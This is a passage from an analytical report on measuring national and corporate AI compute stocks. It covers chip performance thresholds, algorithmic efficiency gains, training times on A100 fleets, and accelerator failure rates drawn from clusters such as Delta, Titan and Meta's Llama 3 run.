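The threshold works less well for the H20, the slowed-down chip for the Chinese market. Its TPP of 2,368 is below the threshold, while the A100, which is four years older, passes with 4,992. That ranking may be reasonable for training, but memory bandwidth often matters more than processing power for generating text, and the H20 has twice the A100's bandwidth and more than the H100's.

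Dean calls TPP a strong proxy for a chip's usefulness in inference, but uses memory bandwidth to calculate how many copies of an AI model a company could run. An H20 is equivalent to 0.15 H100s by TPP but 1.19 by bandwidth.

A holder with 100,000 A100s and 200,000 H20s would have 61,400 H100e in a full count. The cut-off removes all the H20s and leaves 31,500, about half. The H20s also provide 80% of the holder's memory bandwidth, so excluding them would make an estimate of how much text the holder could generate far too low.

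A cut-off can also count a chip's slowness twice. An accelerator with a quarter of an H100's speed already counts as only 0.25 H100e. If the minimum TPP is 4,000, an accelerator with a TPP of 3,999 loses even that weight. Such a sharp drop would make sense only if chips became useless for the task at about that speed, for instance because linking enough of them together was impractical.

Dean's limits are at least fixed, so the count does not change whenever Nvidia releases a better chip. If the rule instead required a quarter of the TPP of the best chip on sale, the B300's TPP of 56,000 would set the minimum at 14,000. That would exclude the A100 and narrowly include the H100, which has a TPP of 15,832. If a chip with a TPP above about 63,300 were then released, every H100 would drop out of the total.

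## The view that only relative standing declines

If a faster chip raises a moving cut-off above the H100, the counted stock of a country with 100,000 H100s and nothing better falls to zero. The country can still train every model it could train the day before. Only its position relative to countries with the new chip has changed.

On this view, obsolescence is purely a loss of relative standing. If a country holds 10% of the world's AI compute and buys nothing for four years while the world total grows 2.5-fold a year, its share falls to about 0.3%. Apart from any chips that fail, its hardware can still do as much computation as before.

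The opposing view is that much of what governments and companies can do with AI depends on how their compute compares with their rivals'. A country defending its networks has to find security flaws before attackers do, and a company selling a chatbot needs one that customers prefer to the alternatives. The same chips are less useful for either purpose when rivals have more compute.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

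Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a developer needs to reach the same result. "Algorithms" here includes training data and methods as well as model design.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 AI models on 38 standard tests into a single scale of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 1.60 on it, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scores 2.65 at its high setting. They then assumed that capability depends on training computation as follows:

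capability = *k* × ln(training operations) + *b*

Here *k* is how much a model gains from extra computation, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues compared larger and smaller models within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in a family share the same data and methods. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

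e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

On these figures, a developer that never buys another chip would gain about 0.3 units of capability a year. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year because leading developers were also using more computation. If a country starts at the frontier and keeps the same hardware for four years, it gains 1.2 units, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while the frontier gains 2.2 units. The country is then 1.0 unit behind, and its best model is about as good as the leaders' models were 22 months earlier.

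So the country has become much more capable but has also fallen far behind, and its rank alone doesn't show the improvement.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because *k* is uncertain. The estimate is fourfold a year using the LLaMA 2 family and twentyfold using LLaMA 3.1, and the full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also had too little data to test whether algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, so they assumed the rate is the same.

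That assumption matters for anyone with a small stock. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes algorithms that help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, one change to a model's design saves about 10% of the computation in a training run of 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient in a run of 10^25.

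Measurements from small runs do show slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using the publicly known methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 operations per run, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, that is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The tests were fairly easy and the runs were ten million times smaller than one of 10^26 operations, so this is weak evidence about large stocks. It does suggest that a university with a few hundred old chips shouldn't expect sixfold gains.

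Patel and Han studied only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good answers. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining. They score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's data. Reinforcement learning also needs computation, but developers can evidently use it to get much more out of a pretrained model of about the same quality.

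### A frontier-scale training run on A100s

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that outsiders tend to overestimate Claude's training computation and that better algorithms account for much of the recent progress (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

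The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In a discussion of backslashN's post on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), Vladimir Nesov argued that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than the limit. Nesov guesses that the first version of Fable 5 used about 3 × 10^26. According to backslashN, the limit includes reinforcement learning.

Old chips can supply 10^26 operations surprisingly quickly. The time a run takes is:

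time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

China is likely to hold about 198,000 A100s, each with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second using 16-bit numbers. A well-run cluster could plausibly achieve 35% of its peak speed in practice, a share called its utilization. At that rate, the chips together would perform 2.16 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations in about 54 days.

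By this calculation, chips with a 2020 design could supply the computation for a 2026 frontier model in under two months. The whole fleet amounts to about 62,400 H100-equivalents, a small fraction of what a leading American company owns.

The sum assumes, however, that one developer controls every chip. In reality many companies, universities and government bodies own them, in different cities. Putting them together would take a machine with about as many chips as Colossus, the system of 200,000 chips built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Colossus was the largest known AI supercomputer in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. A developer that controls only some of the chips needs correspondingly longer:

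| A100s in the run | Days at 35% utilization | Days at 20% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 198,000 | 54 | 94 |
| 99,000 | 107 | 187 |
| 49,500 | 214 | 375 |
| 19,800 | 535 | 937 |

Utilization also tends to fall as a run spreads over more chips, because the chips must constantly exchange results and sit idle when the network between them is slow. Servers bought for separate data centers usually lack the fast links that a single large run needs, and connecting them over long distances adds to the idle time. A crash can cause further delay by sending the whole run back to its last saved copy.

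The owners also have other uses for their chips. Some chips have to keep answering users' requests during those 54 days, and a developer needs a lot of computation for experiments before it knows what to train. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) considered a similar problem with Huawei's Ascend chips, which in theory could together perform 10^28 operations a year, enough for a hundred runs of 10^26. They thought the chips probably couldn't produce leading models, because dozens of developers shared them, much of the capacity went to inference, and large Huawei clusters had poor utilization.

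Even a developer that solved all these problems would need Anthropic's methods, or equally good ones. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, methods three years out of date are 216 times less efficient. A run of 10^26 operations using them would achieve only what an up-to-date developer could with about 5 × 10^23. According to IT之家, McCandlish believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its peers do, so the 10^26 figure may not apply even to other leading companies.

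The 54 days are therefore close to the minimum time such a run would take. They show that the number of operations required wouldn't stop a country with this many A100s from training a frontier model, though a lack of organization or know-how might.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper training helps everyone, including the leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects. Through the access effect, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls over time, so more developers can afford it. Through the performance effect, a given amount of money buys better performance over time.

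Image recognition shows how strong the access effect can be. Training a program to correctly classify 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues write the relationship between money and performance as two steps:

performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(investment))

The inner function, *f*ₕ, converts money into operations and improves as the price of chip speed falls. The outer function, *f*ₐ, converts operations into performance and improves with algorithms. A holder that cannot replace its chips benefits only from better algorithms. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and the price of chip speed falls by 29% a year, a developer that spends the same sum on new chips every year can do about 8.5 times as much with it each year as the year before, while the owner of a fixed stock gets only the sixfold gain.

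Even so, the access effect on old hardware is large. If 198,000 A100s can train a model in 54 days this year, sixfold yearly gains would let about 33,000 train an equally capable one in the same time next year, and 5,500 the year after. With fourfold yearly gains, the same training would take about 12,400 A100s after two years, and with twentyfold gains about 500.

Pilz and colleagues use three imagined developers to explain why large investors usually reach new capabilities first: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can build a model with a certain ability, "Capability X". Efficiency then improves for all three, and the large investor is the first to build such a model because it was closest to being able to. Further improvements let the company do the same, and later the individual. By then the large investor has used those improvements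 to reach abilities the other two lack.

The largest investors' lead can grow, because they raise their spending fastest and keep some of their best algorithms to themselves. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. A lagging developer can catch up faster if a leader publishes a model's parameters or someone steals them, because it can then run the model without paying to train it.

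Kaplan's figures might seem to undermine this account, because if fewer than 10^26 operations are enough for a frontier model, a developer with a hundred times that capacity has no obvious advantage in a single run. More pretraining doesn't guarantee a better product either. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was clearly better than o3 at predicting text but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, 12 points below o3.

But a large stock is useful for more than the final training run. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, yet he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers need it to test ideas, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. A company that can run ten times as many experiments will probably find better algorithms sooner. Its advantage is then better algorithms rather than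 a larger training run, and a holder of old chips depends on those algorithms leaking out.

The lead matters much less once a task has been solved. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Further efficiency gains hardly help the leaders at that task, while everyone else catches up.

### Which uses depend on rank

Whether an unchanged stock has lost capability depends on what its owner needs it for:

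| Use | What the owner needs | Effect of keeping the same chips |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering spam, translating documents | A fixed standard of quality | Results hold steady or improve |
| Training a model with a given ability | A fixed level of capability | Training takes less time each year |
| Developing a weapon with AI's help | A fixed level of dangerous capability | The threshold gets easier to reach |
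| Supplying employees with coding agents | Enough capacity for heavier use | Capacity covers less of the demand, unless efficiency rises as fast |
| Defending computer networks | To find flaws before attackers do | Defense weakens if attackers add compute |
| Selling AI services | A better or cheaper product than competitors offer | Sales suffer if competitors add compute |
| Making a discovery first | To finish before other researchers | The chance of winning falls |

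The view that only rank declines is correct for the uses in the first three rows. A court that translates its files with a model from 2024 loses nothing when someone in another country trains a better one. The same logic applies to dangerous uses. If designing a certain pathogen takes a model of a certain ability, five-year-old chips become more dangerous each year as the computation needed for that model falls. Some specialized models already need little computation. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train.

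Cyber defense is different because the standard depends on the attacker. Suppose a country and an attacker both search the same software for one hidden flaw, and each side's chance of finding it in any given hour is proportional to its compute. The chance that the country finds it first is:

country's compute ÷ (country's compute + attacker's compute)

If the country and the attacker have equal compute, the country's chance is 50%. If the country then buys nothing for four years while the attacker's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the attacker ends up with 39 times as much. The country's chance falls to 2.5%, even though its chips check at least as much code per hour as before. Better algorithms don't restore the balance if both sides have them, because they speed up both searches equally.

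In real contests, a defender can check its software before releasing it, which gives it a head start, but an attacker may need only one flaw while the defender has to find them all. If the software has ten flaws and the defender has ten times the attacker's compute, the defender has a 91% chance of finding any particular flaw first but only a 39% chance of finding all ten first. Pilz and colleagues point out that even where models have stopped improving, the side with more compute can run more copies of them or run them faster. They also warn that this may not be enough in some fields. For example, a very good protein model may fail to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a worse model.

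A holder that buys chips steadily can still fall behind its competitors. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Each new Ascend chip that Huawei makes increases what China can do, but if most of Nvidia's chips go to China's competitors, China's position may still get worse in any contest that depends on total compute.

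Markets mix the two kinds of use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. GPT-5.5 scored eight points higher on Epoch AI's capability index and cost 7.5 times as much per token (a word or piece of a word) generated. GPT-5.5 is probably larger and costs more to run, which explains part of the price difference. But Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price was gross margin, while Moonshot charged little more than its costs. A modest lead can therefore be worth a great deal to the seller. Buyers benefited whichever model they chose, since even Kimi K2.6 was about as capable as GPT-5 had been nine months earlier.

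A company can still benefit from a lead after competitors catch up, because customers who have built its model into their daily work may stay with it even when a competitor's is just as good. A country that comes second in such a market may never get the customers that its chips could have served.

Relative standing also matters for some research goals and not for others. When two companies want a patent on the same drug, the slower one may get nothing, but a health ministry that wants a treatment for its patients may not need to do the research itself if another country finds one first.

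### Requirements that rise

An unchanged stock of chips can do less of some jobs as those jobs become more demanding, even if no competitor adds chips. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, both of the Blackwell generation, could have generated with Kimi K2.6 at the end of 2025. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the estimate was 20 billion tokens per second. It fell to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical for coding agents, and to 500 million with 128,000.

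The chips are the same in all three cases, but their output differs by a factor of 40. If a company's programmers switch from short questions to agents that read whole software projects, the company may run short of compute even if it still has all its chips.

Demand is also growing quickly. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed, by Google and by all providers together, was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. To keep up with such growth without buying more chips, an owner whose chips are fully busy would have to cut the computation per token tenfold every year. Epoch AI cautions that token counts are an imperfect measure of demand, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from small models.

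Rising demand reduces what a stock can do only for an owner who has to meet it, such as a national health service that has promised an AI assistant to every doctor. An owner whose needs stay the same, such as a laboratory that runs the same analysis every week, may need fewer chips, because more efficient small models can take over many existing tasks.

### When absolute capability does fall

New models can be too large for the memory of older servers. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each, such as Kimi K2.6, takes up 500 GB. It fits on a server with eight 80 GB A100s, which has 640 GB, but not on one with eight of the original 40 GB A100s, which has 320 GB. The owner of the smaller server can still run its older models, so at first it only misses out on further gains. It loses an ability it already had if it can't keep those models in service, for example because the software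 that runs them no longer receives security fixes.

Failures reduce capability more directly. If half the A100s in a fleet fail and nobody replaces them, the rest can serve only half as many requests with the same model and software. The training run that took 54 days would take 107.

For training, better algorithms may more than make up for the lost chips. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, less than five months of progress offsets the loss of half the chips. At the 1.9-fold yearly rate from Patel and Han's small runs, that takes about 13 months. The embargoed stock in the earlier example, built up during 2.5-fold growth, loses more than half its remaining chips in its sixth year, when the working share falls from 28% to 12%. Algorithms would have to become about 2.3 times as efficient that year to keep the owner's training capacity level. Sixfold progress would be more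 than enough, but with 1.9-fold progress the owner could do less training than the year before, regardless of its rank.

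## How fast accelerators fail under sustained load

Every way of counting a compute stock excludes dead accelerators, so anyone estimating a stock needs some idea of how many chips die each year. Published figures range from under 1% to a third or more, mostly because they count different events. For example, in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. They found 14,821 critical errors in the logs of its 448 A100s over 895 days, during which the operators replaced four of the chips.

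### Errors, interruptions, repairs and permanent failures

Most errors leave the chip unharmed. If a single bit in memory flips, the hardware usually corrects it. If two bits flip together, the hardware can detect the error but can't correct it, and the job using that memory has to stop. Restarting the job is sometimes enough, but at other times an operator has to reset the GPU, reseat a connector or send the server for repair. These interruptions shrink the compute stock only if the chip never returns to service.

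*Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting AI training after faults, calls a hardware fault "fatal" if the hardware needs a reset, a repair or a replacement before it can run again. Some fatal faults last only minutes. All other hardware faults clear when the job restarts on the same machines. *Leto* cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting resolved 73% of failures.

One of Delta's H100s had a double-bit memory error that ended a user's job. The operators had to take the server out of use and reset the GPU, which took 19 hours. A similar error on another H100 caused two minutes of downtime. On average, Delta's GPU servers were available more than 99% of the time, so temporary faults removed less than 1% of the machine's capacity.

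Meta's research clusters handle faults similarly. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of records from two clusters with 24,000 A100s. Software checks every server every five minutes. If it finds a serious fault, it immediately removes the server and restarts the job elsewhere. The server returns once it passes all the checks, so a count of removals would include some servers several times. Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 "lemons" that kept failing, about 1.3% of the roughly 3,000 servers.

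The faulty chip can also be hard to identify. GPUs in a training job constantly wait for each other's results, and one that receives nothing for several minutes reports a timeout, even though it may be working perfectly itself.

### How accelerators break

The risk of failure is usually high in a chip's first weeks, when defective parts give out. It then stays low and fairly steady for years before rising again as parts wear out. Engineers call this the bathtub curve, after the shape of the graph. On the flat bottom of the tub, the survival curve is simple:

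share still working after *t* years = (1 − annual failure rate)^*t*

At 1% a year, 95% of a cohort still works after five years. At 9% a year, 62% does.

**Early defects**, such as poor solder joints or loose connectors, come from manufacturing and installation and cause the high failure rate at the start of the curve. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had solder problems before it entered full service. It completed only 92% to 93% of its jobs in a 14-day stress test that required 95%, according to HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification*. Operators run such tests partly to make weak parts fail before real work depends on them.

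**Electromigration** damages the microscopic metal wires inside a chip. Electrons flowing through a wire slowly push its atoms along until a gap opens. Engineers estimate how long this takes with Black's equation:

typical time to failure = *A* × *J*^−n × e^(*E* ÷ *kT*)

Here *J* is the current density, *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. *A*, *n* and *E* depend on the metal and the design. With a typical *E* of 0.9 electronvolts, a wire at 80°C fails about 2.4 times as fast as the same wire at 70°C. Chip designers keep the current low enough for the wires to last many years, so electromigration should matter mainly in old chips or very hot ones.

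**Transistor ageing** is also a form of wear. A transistor switches when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Over the years, voltage and heat trap electric charge in the thin insulating layer under the gate, and the transistor switches more slowly. Chipmakers leave a safety margin for this. Once ageing uses up the margin, the chip produces errors at its rated speed, but it may still work at a lower speed, in which case it has lost only part of its computing power.

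**Solder fatigue** comes from repeated heating and cooling. A chip and its circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm, which strains the solder between them until it cracks. The number of cycles a joint can survive falls roughly with the square of the temperature swing, so halving the swing allows about four times as many.

Steady work is therefore easier on solder than repeated stopping and starting. But AI training isn't always steady. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 language models, tens of thousands of GPUs can pause at once to save their progress, changing the data center's power use by tens of megawatts. Temperature swings also damage connectors. On Delta, servers lost contact with an A100 ten times. Cui and colleagues say this fault often comes from a loose connection or from contacts damaged by heating and cooling.

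**Stacked-memory faults** affect the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor, whose chips are stacked on top of each other, making it harder for heat to escape. Uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on Delta's H100s as on its A100s. Much of the difference is due to the H100s having more memory (96 GB versus 40 GB). Per gigabyte, their error rate was about a third higher.

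The A100 and H100 each have up to 512 spare rows of memory cells to replace faulty ones. Delta's H100s had eight recorded replacement failures in 146 days, which Cui and colleagues attribute to a lack of spare rows. The A100s had none in a much longer period.

**Power and cooling parts** also wear out, but a technician can usually replace a fan, pump or power supply without touching the accelerators. The failure of a small power component on the accelerator's own card is a bigger problem. The processor may be intact, but the card is useless unless someone repairs it, as workshops in China do with banned Nvidia cards. Poor cooling also makes other parts wear out faster. Heat can reduce a chip's output even before it causes damage. Meta's training throughput varied by 1% to 2% over the day because GPUs ran more slowly in the midday heat.

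### The Llama 3 training run

The best-known failure figures for the H100 come from the training of Llama 3's largest version. Meta used 16,384 H100s and published the causes of every unexpected interruption over 54 days. There were 419, in addition to 47 planned ones. The following causes involved the GPUs:

| Cause | Interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 |
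| Memory on the GPU chip itself | 19 |
| GPU system processor | 17 |
| Silent data corruption (wrong results without an error message) | 6 |
| GPU thermal interface and sensor | 6 |

The first two rows add up to 220 and the whole table to 268. To turn these counts into yearly rates, we divide by the total time that the GPUs ran:

16,384 GPUs × 54 days ÷ 365 = 2,424 GPU-years

220 ÷ 2,424 = 9% a year

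268 ÷ 2,424 = 11% a year

Meta reported the GPUs' share of unexpected interruptions as 58.7%, but its counts, 268 of 419, give 64%. The counts are probably right, because they add up to 419, while the percentages add up to only 95%.

The 9% and 11% figures are based on job interruptions, so they don't measure the share of H100s that would die in a year. A GPU that stops a job, recovers and stops another job appears twice in the table. Meta doesn't specify how many GPUs it discarded. It reports only three significant manual interventions, but that isn't a count of dead chips, because automatic systems can replace a broken server with a spare.

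Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses all 419 interruptions to get one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or 17% a year. This rate is sensible for deciding how often a training run should save its progress, since any interruption can destroy unsaved work. It would be far too high as an estimate of how fast the stock shrinks, because it includes interruptions caused by software bugs and network cables.

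Meta has since reduced the interruption rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job with about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 figure was about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. Faulty GPU processors fell from the leading cause of interruptions to fourth place after Meta fixed some specific faults and isolated malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. HBM became the leading cause.

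Salpekar and colleagues classified 678 interruptions, of which 214 clearly involved a GPU's processor, memory or thermal parts. With eight GPUs per server, that is a rate of 3.3% per GPU per year. Including all silent data corruption and all faults in PCIe devices (parts that plug into the server's main internal connection, such as GPUs and storage drives) raises the rate to just under 6%.

The silent data corruption shows how misleading such counts can be. It caused 37 interruptions, and Meta traced them to seven servers.

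For very large training runs, however, interruptions can matter more than dead chips. Meta's production data show that a job with 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. If all the GPUs have to restart together, they can lose 10 of those minutes, leaving 44% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues raised the training share to 80% by restarting only the affected group of GPUs while the others kept working.

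China would need a similar system to use its roughly 198,000 A100s in a single training run. If they caused interruptions as often as Meta's GPUs did, the run would stop about every nine minutes. A ten-minute restart couldn't finish before the next interruption, so the run would make little progress even if almost all the chips were in good condition.

### Titan's defective cards

Titan provides a much longer record. It had 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, one per server, and ran until 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) analyzes more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation.

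*GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018) reports that GPU faults stopped a job on the Titan supercomputer only about once a week during the first two years, although planners had expected a failure every day. The rate began to rise in July 2015. Double-bit memory errors stopped 47 jobs in the first two months of 2016, compared with 58 in all of 2015. At the worst point, Titan was losing an average of 12 servers a day.

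Investigators from Oak Ridge, Nvidia and the manufacturer Cray traced the problem to a manufacturing defect on the card, not in the GPU chip. Resistors on the card failed because the silver inside them corroded, and heat and age made failure more likely.

Oak Ridge could not easily repair the cards, and Nvidia no longer made them. Nvidia eventually found or manufactured enough replacements for about half the machine, and by July 2017 Oak Ridge had replaced 9,500 GPUs. Many of the GPUs it removed still worked, but Nvidia had predicted they would fail based on their age, location and exposure to heat. Counting every replacement as a failure would therefore greatly overstate the number of failures.

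In *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023), Min, Hong and colleagues separated Titan's GPUs by installation date. Of the 19,319 installed before 2016, 4,220 (22%) failed, many at about 3.5 years old. Only a few of those installed later failed, but they had also been in service for less time. Min and colleagues warn against combining the two batches because they failed for different reasons.

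Titan is also sometimes said to have had 2.9 years between failures per GPU. That may be the average age of the GPUs that failed, which would leave out all those that didn't. It can't be an average for the whole machine, because 18,688 GPUs each failing every 2.9 years would have produced nearly 39,000 failures in six years, about nine times as many as the older batch recorded. Even 12 lost servers a day amounts to one failure per GPU every 4.3 years.

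Survival analysis avoids that mistake by including GPUs that were still working when they left the machine:

share surviving = (1 − *d*₁ ÷ *n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂ ÷ *n*₂) × …

At each age, *d* is the number of GPUs that fail and *n* is the number still in service. Suppose 1,000 GPUs reach age three. Operators then remove 500 that still work, and 50 of the remaining 500 fail during the next year. Dividing 50 by 1,000 would give a failure rate of 5%. Survival analysis divides by the 500 still in service, which gives 10%.

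The method can still go wrong if operators remove the GPUs that are most likely to fail, as Oak Ridge did. The remaining GPUs are then unusually healthy, so the survival curve overstates how long GPUs last unless the analyst corrects for the removals. The blogger Goedecke (2026) notes in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that Ostrouchov and colleagues tried to account for this.

Goedecke also took survival shares from their charts. Titan's cabinets held three levels of GPUs, with cold air entering from below. On the bottom level, more than 95% of the GPUs survived for three years. After six years, more than 90% of the GPUs in that level's coolest positions still worked, as did more than 60% of those in its warmest positions. These six-year shares correspond to average losses of at most 1.7% a year in the coolest positions and 8% a year in the warmest. *SSH-Net* (2026), which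 reanalyzes the same records, also finds lower survival on the top level than on the bottom.

The replacement cards were much more reliable. From the loss rates they were using in mid-2017, Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job on 4,000 new GPUs would run for 57 hours on average before a failure, compared with 11 hours on 4,000 old ones.

A hidden defect can disable thousands of chips of the same age within a year or two. Replacements were hard to find even for an American national laboratory that had Nvidia's cooperation, and a country under an embargo could face the same problem with less help.

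### Fleets with counted replacements

Delta's replacement records come closest to a direct measurement of permanent failures in recent AI chips. The operators replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days because they failed to start up, a rate of 0.4% a year. They replaced two of 608 H100s in 146 days because of memory faults, a rate of 0.8% a year.

Such small numbers make the rates uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.1% to 0.9% a year for the A100s and 0.1% to 3% for the H100s. Delta's GPUs were also used less than those in a busy AI data center, with average utilization of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. If wear depends only on hours of use, running them all the time would raise the rates to about 0.7% and 2%.

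Older chips can also have low failure rates. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a machine from 128 second-hand V100s, a model released in 2017, and ran language models on it for a year. They recorded 58 incidents, of which eight were hardware failures and only one was a GPU failure. The GPU failure rate was again about 0.8% a year, although a single failure is compatible with a rate anywhere from almost zero to 4%.

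Cao and colleagues stress-tested the GPUs before installing them and rejected unsuitable ones, so the result doesn't apply to every old V100. Testing also lets buyers of second-hand chips avoid some of the previous owner's failures. As a further precaution, Cao and colleagues recommend having 10% more GPUs than the work requires.

*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI services running after faults, cites higher hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many faults requiring repair by the vendor. It doesn't specify whether these are percentages of servers or of something else. If they refer to servers with eight GPUs each, and every failure involved one GPU, the rate is 3% to 7.5% per GPU per year. Some of the faults would have been in other parts, though, and the vendor presumably repaired many of the affected machines.

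### The claim that GPUs last three years at most

The Tom's Hardware article *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* (Shilov, 2024) popularized a much shorter estimate of GPU lifespan. According to the article, a GPU in an AI data center typically lasts one to two years, and three at most, if it is in use 60% to 70% of the time.

Shilov took the claim from Tech Fund, an anonymous investor on Twitter, who had quoted an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Shilov could not verify the architect's identity. Goedecke found that the tweet showed what looked like part of an interview transcript. Similar screenshots on the same account came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions. The architect was probably speaking in such an interview and offered an opinion without any failure data.

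In the same article, Shilov used the Llama 3 interruptions to estimate that 9% of GPUs fail each year and about 27% fail within three years. About 73% would then still be working at an age the architect thought none would reach. The 9% estimate also overstates the rate of permanent failures.

Delta is a better test. If most GPUs died within two years, its operators would have had to replace hundreds of A100s in the 895 days, even allowing for somewhat lighter use, but they replaced only four. The architect may have seen a particularly bad group of chips, or may have meant how long a company wants to keep a GPU, but three years is wrong as a general limit on how long the hardware works.

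Reports of long-lived fleets offer limited support for the same conclusion. According to Goedecke, Google has said publicly that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilization, but that statement doesn't include how many others of the same age had failed.

In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud division said it had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, so none of those servers was six years old yet. Amazon could also have replaced individual GPUs and kept the servers, and it may have had unused A100s in storage for that purpose.

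Summit, the supercomputer that succeeded Titan, ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024. Goedecke found no evidence that Oak Ridge had to buy a second set. A mass replacement like Titan's would probably have attracted attention, but replacing fewer GPUs during ordinary maintenance might not have. In a report no better sourced than the architect's claim, an anonymous commenter on the forum Hacker News said that an academic cluster had lost fewer than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or at most about 3.7% a year.

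### Old H100s and liquid cooling

None of these records shows how H100s behave after their fifth year, since the oldest H100s are only about four years old. H100s also draw 700 watts, more than the chips with longer records, which draw 400 (A100), 300 (V100) and 235 (Titan's K20X). Their cooling is also stronger, so they don't necessarily run hotter, but the higher power leaves a smaller safety margin if the cooling fails.

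Low losses in the first year don't rule out heavy losses later. Suppose a fleet loses 1.5% of its chips in its first year. If the risk of failure stays constant, 93% of the chips survive five years and 89% survive eight. If the risk grows in proportion to age, the share surviving after *t* years is e^(−0.0151*t*²), which is 69% after five years and 38% after eight.

Delta's A100s can't be following the second curve, which predicts a loss of about 9% within the 895 days, because the actual loss was 0.9%. The 146 days of data on the H100s are too few to rule out that curve for them.

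Many of the newest accelerators give off so much heat that data centers cool them with liquid. Nobody has published a comparison of permanent failure rates for similar AI chips under air and liquid cooling. Liquid cooling should slow electromigration if the chips run cooler, and reduce solder fatigue if their temperature is steadier. But liquid can leak, and a pump failure or a blocked pipe could overheat many chips at once. Summit's water-cooled V100s ran for six years, but each used less than a third of the power of a B200.

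### A plausible range

The main rates differ mostly in what they measure:

| Source | Chips | What the rate counts | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 H100s | GPU-related interruptions | 9–11% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs | GPU-related interruptions | About 3–6% |
| Goedecke, from Titan's records | K20Xs on the bottom level | Failures over six years | From under 2% to 8% |
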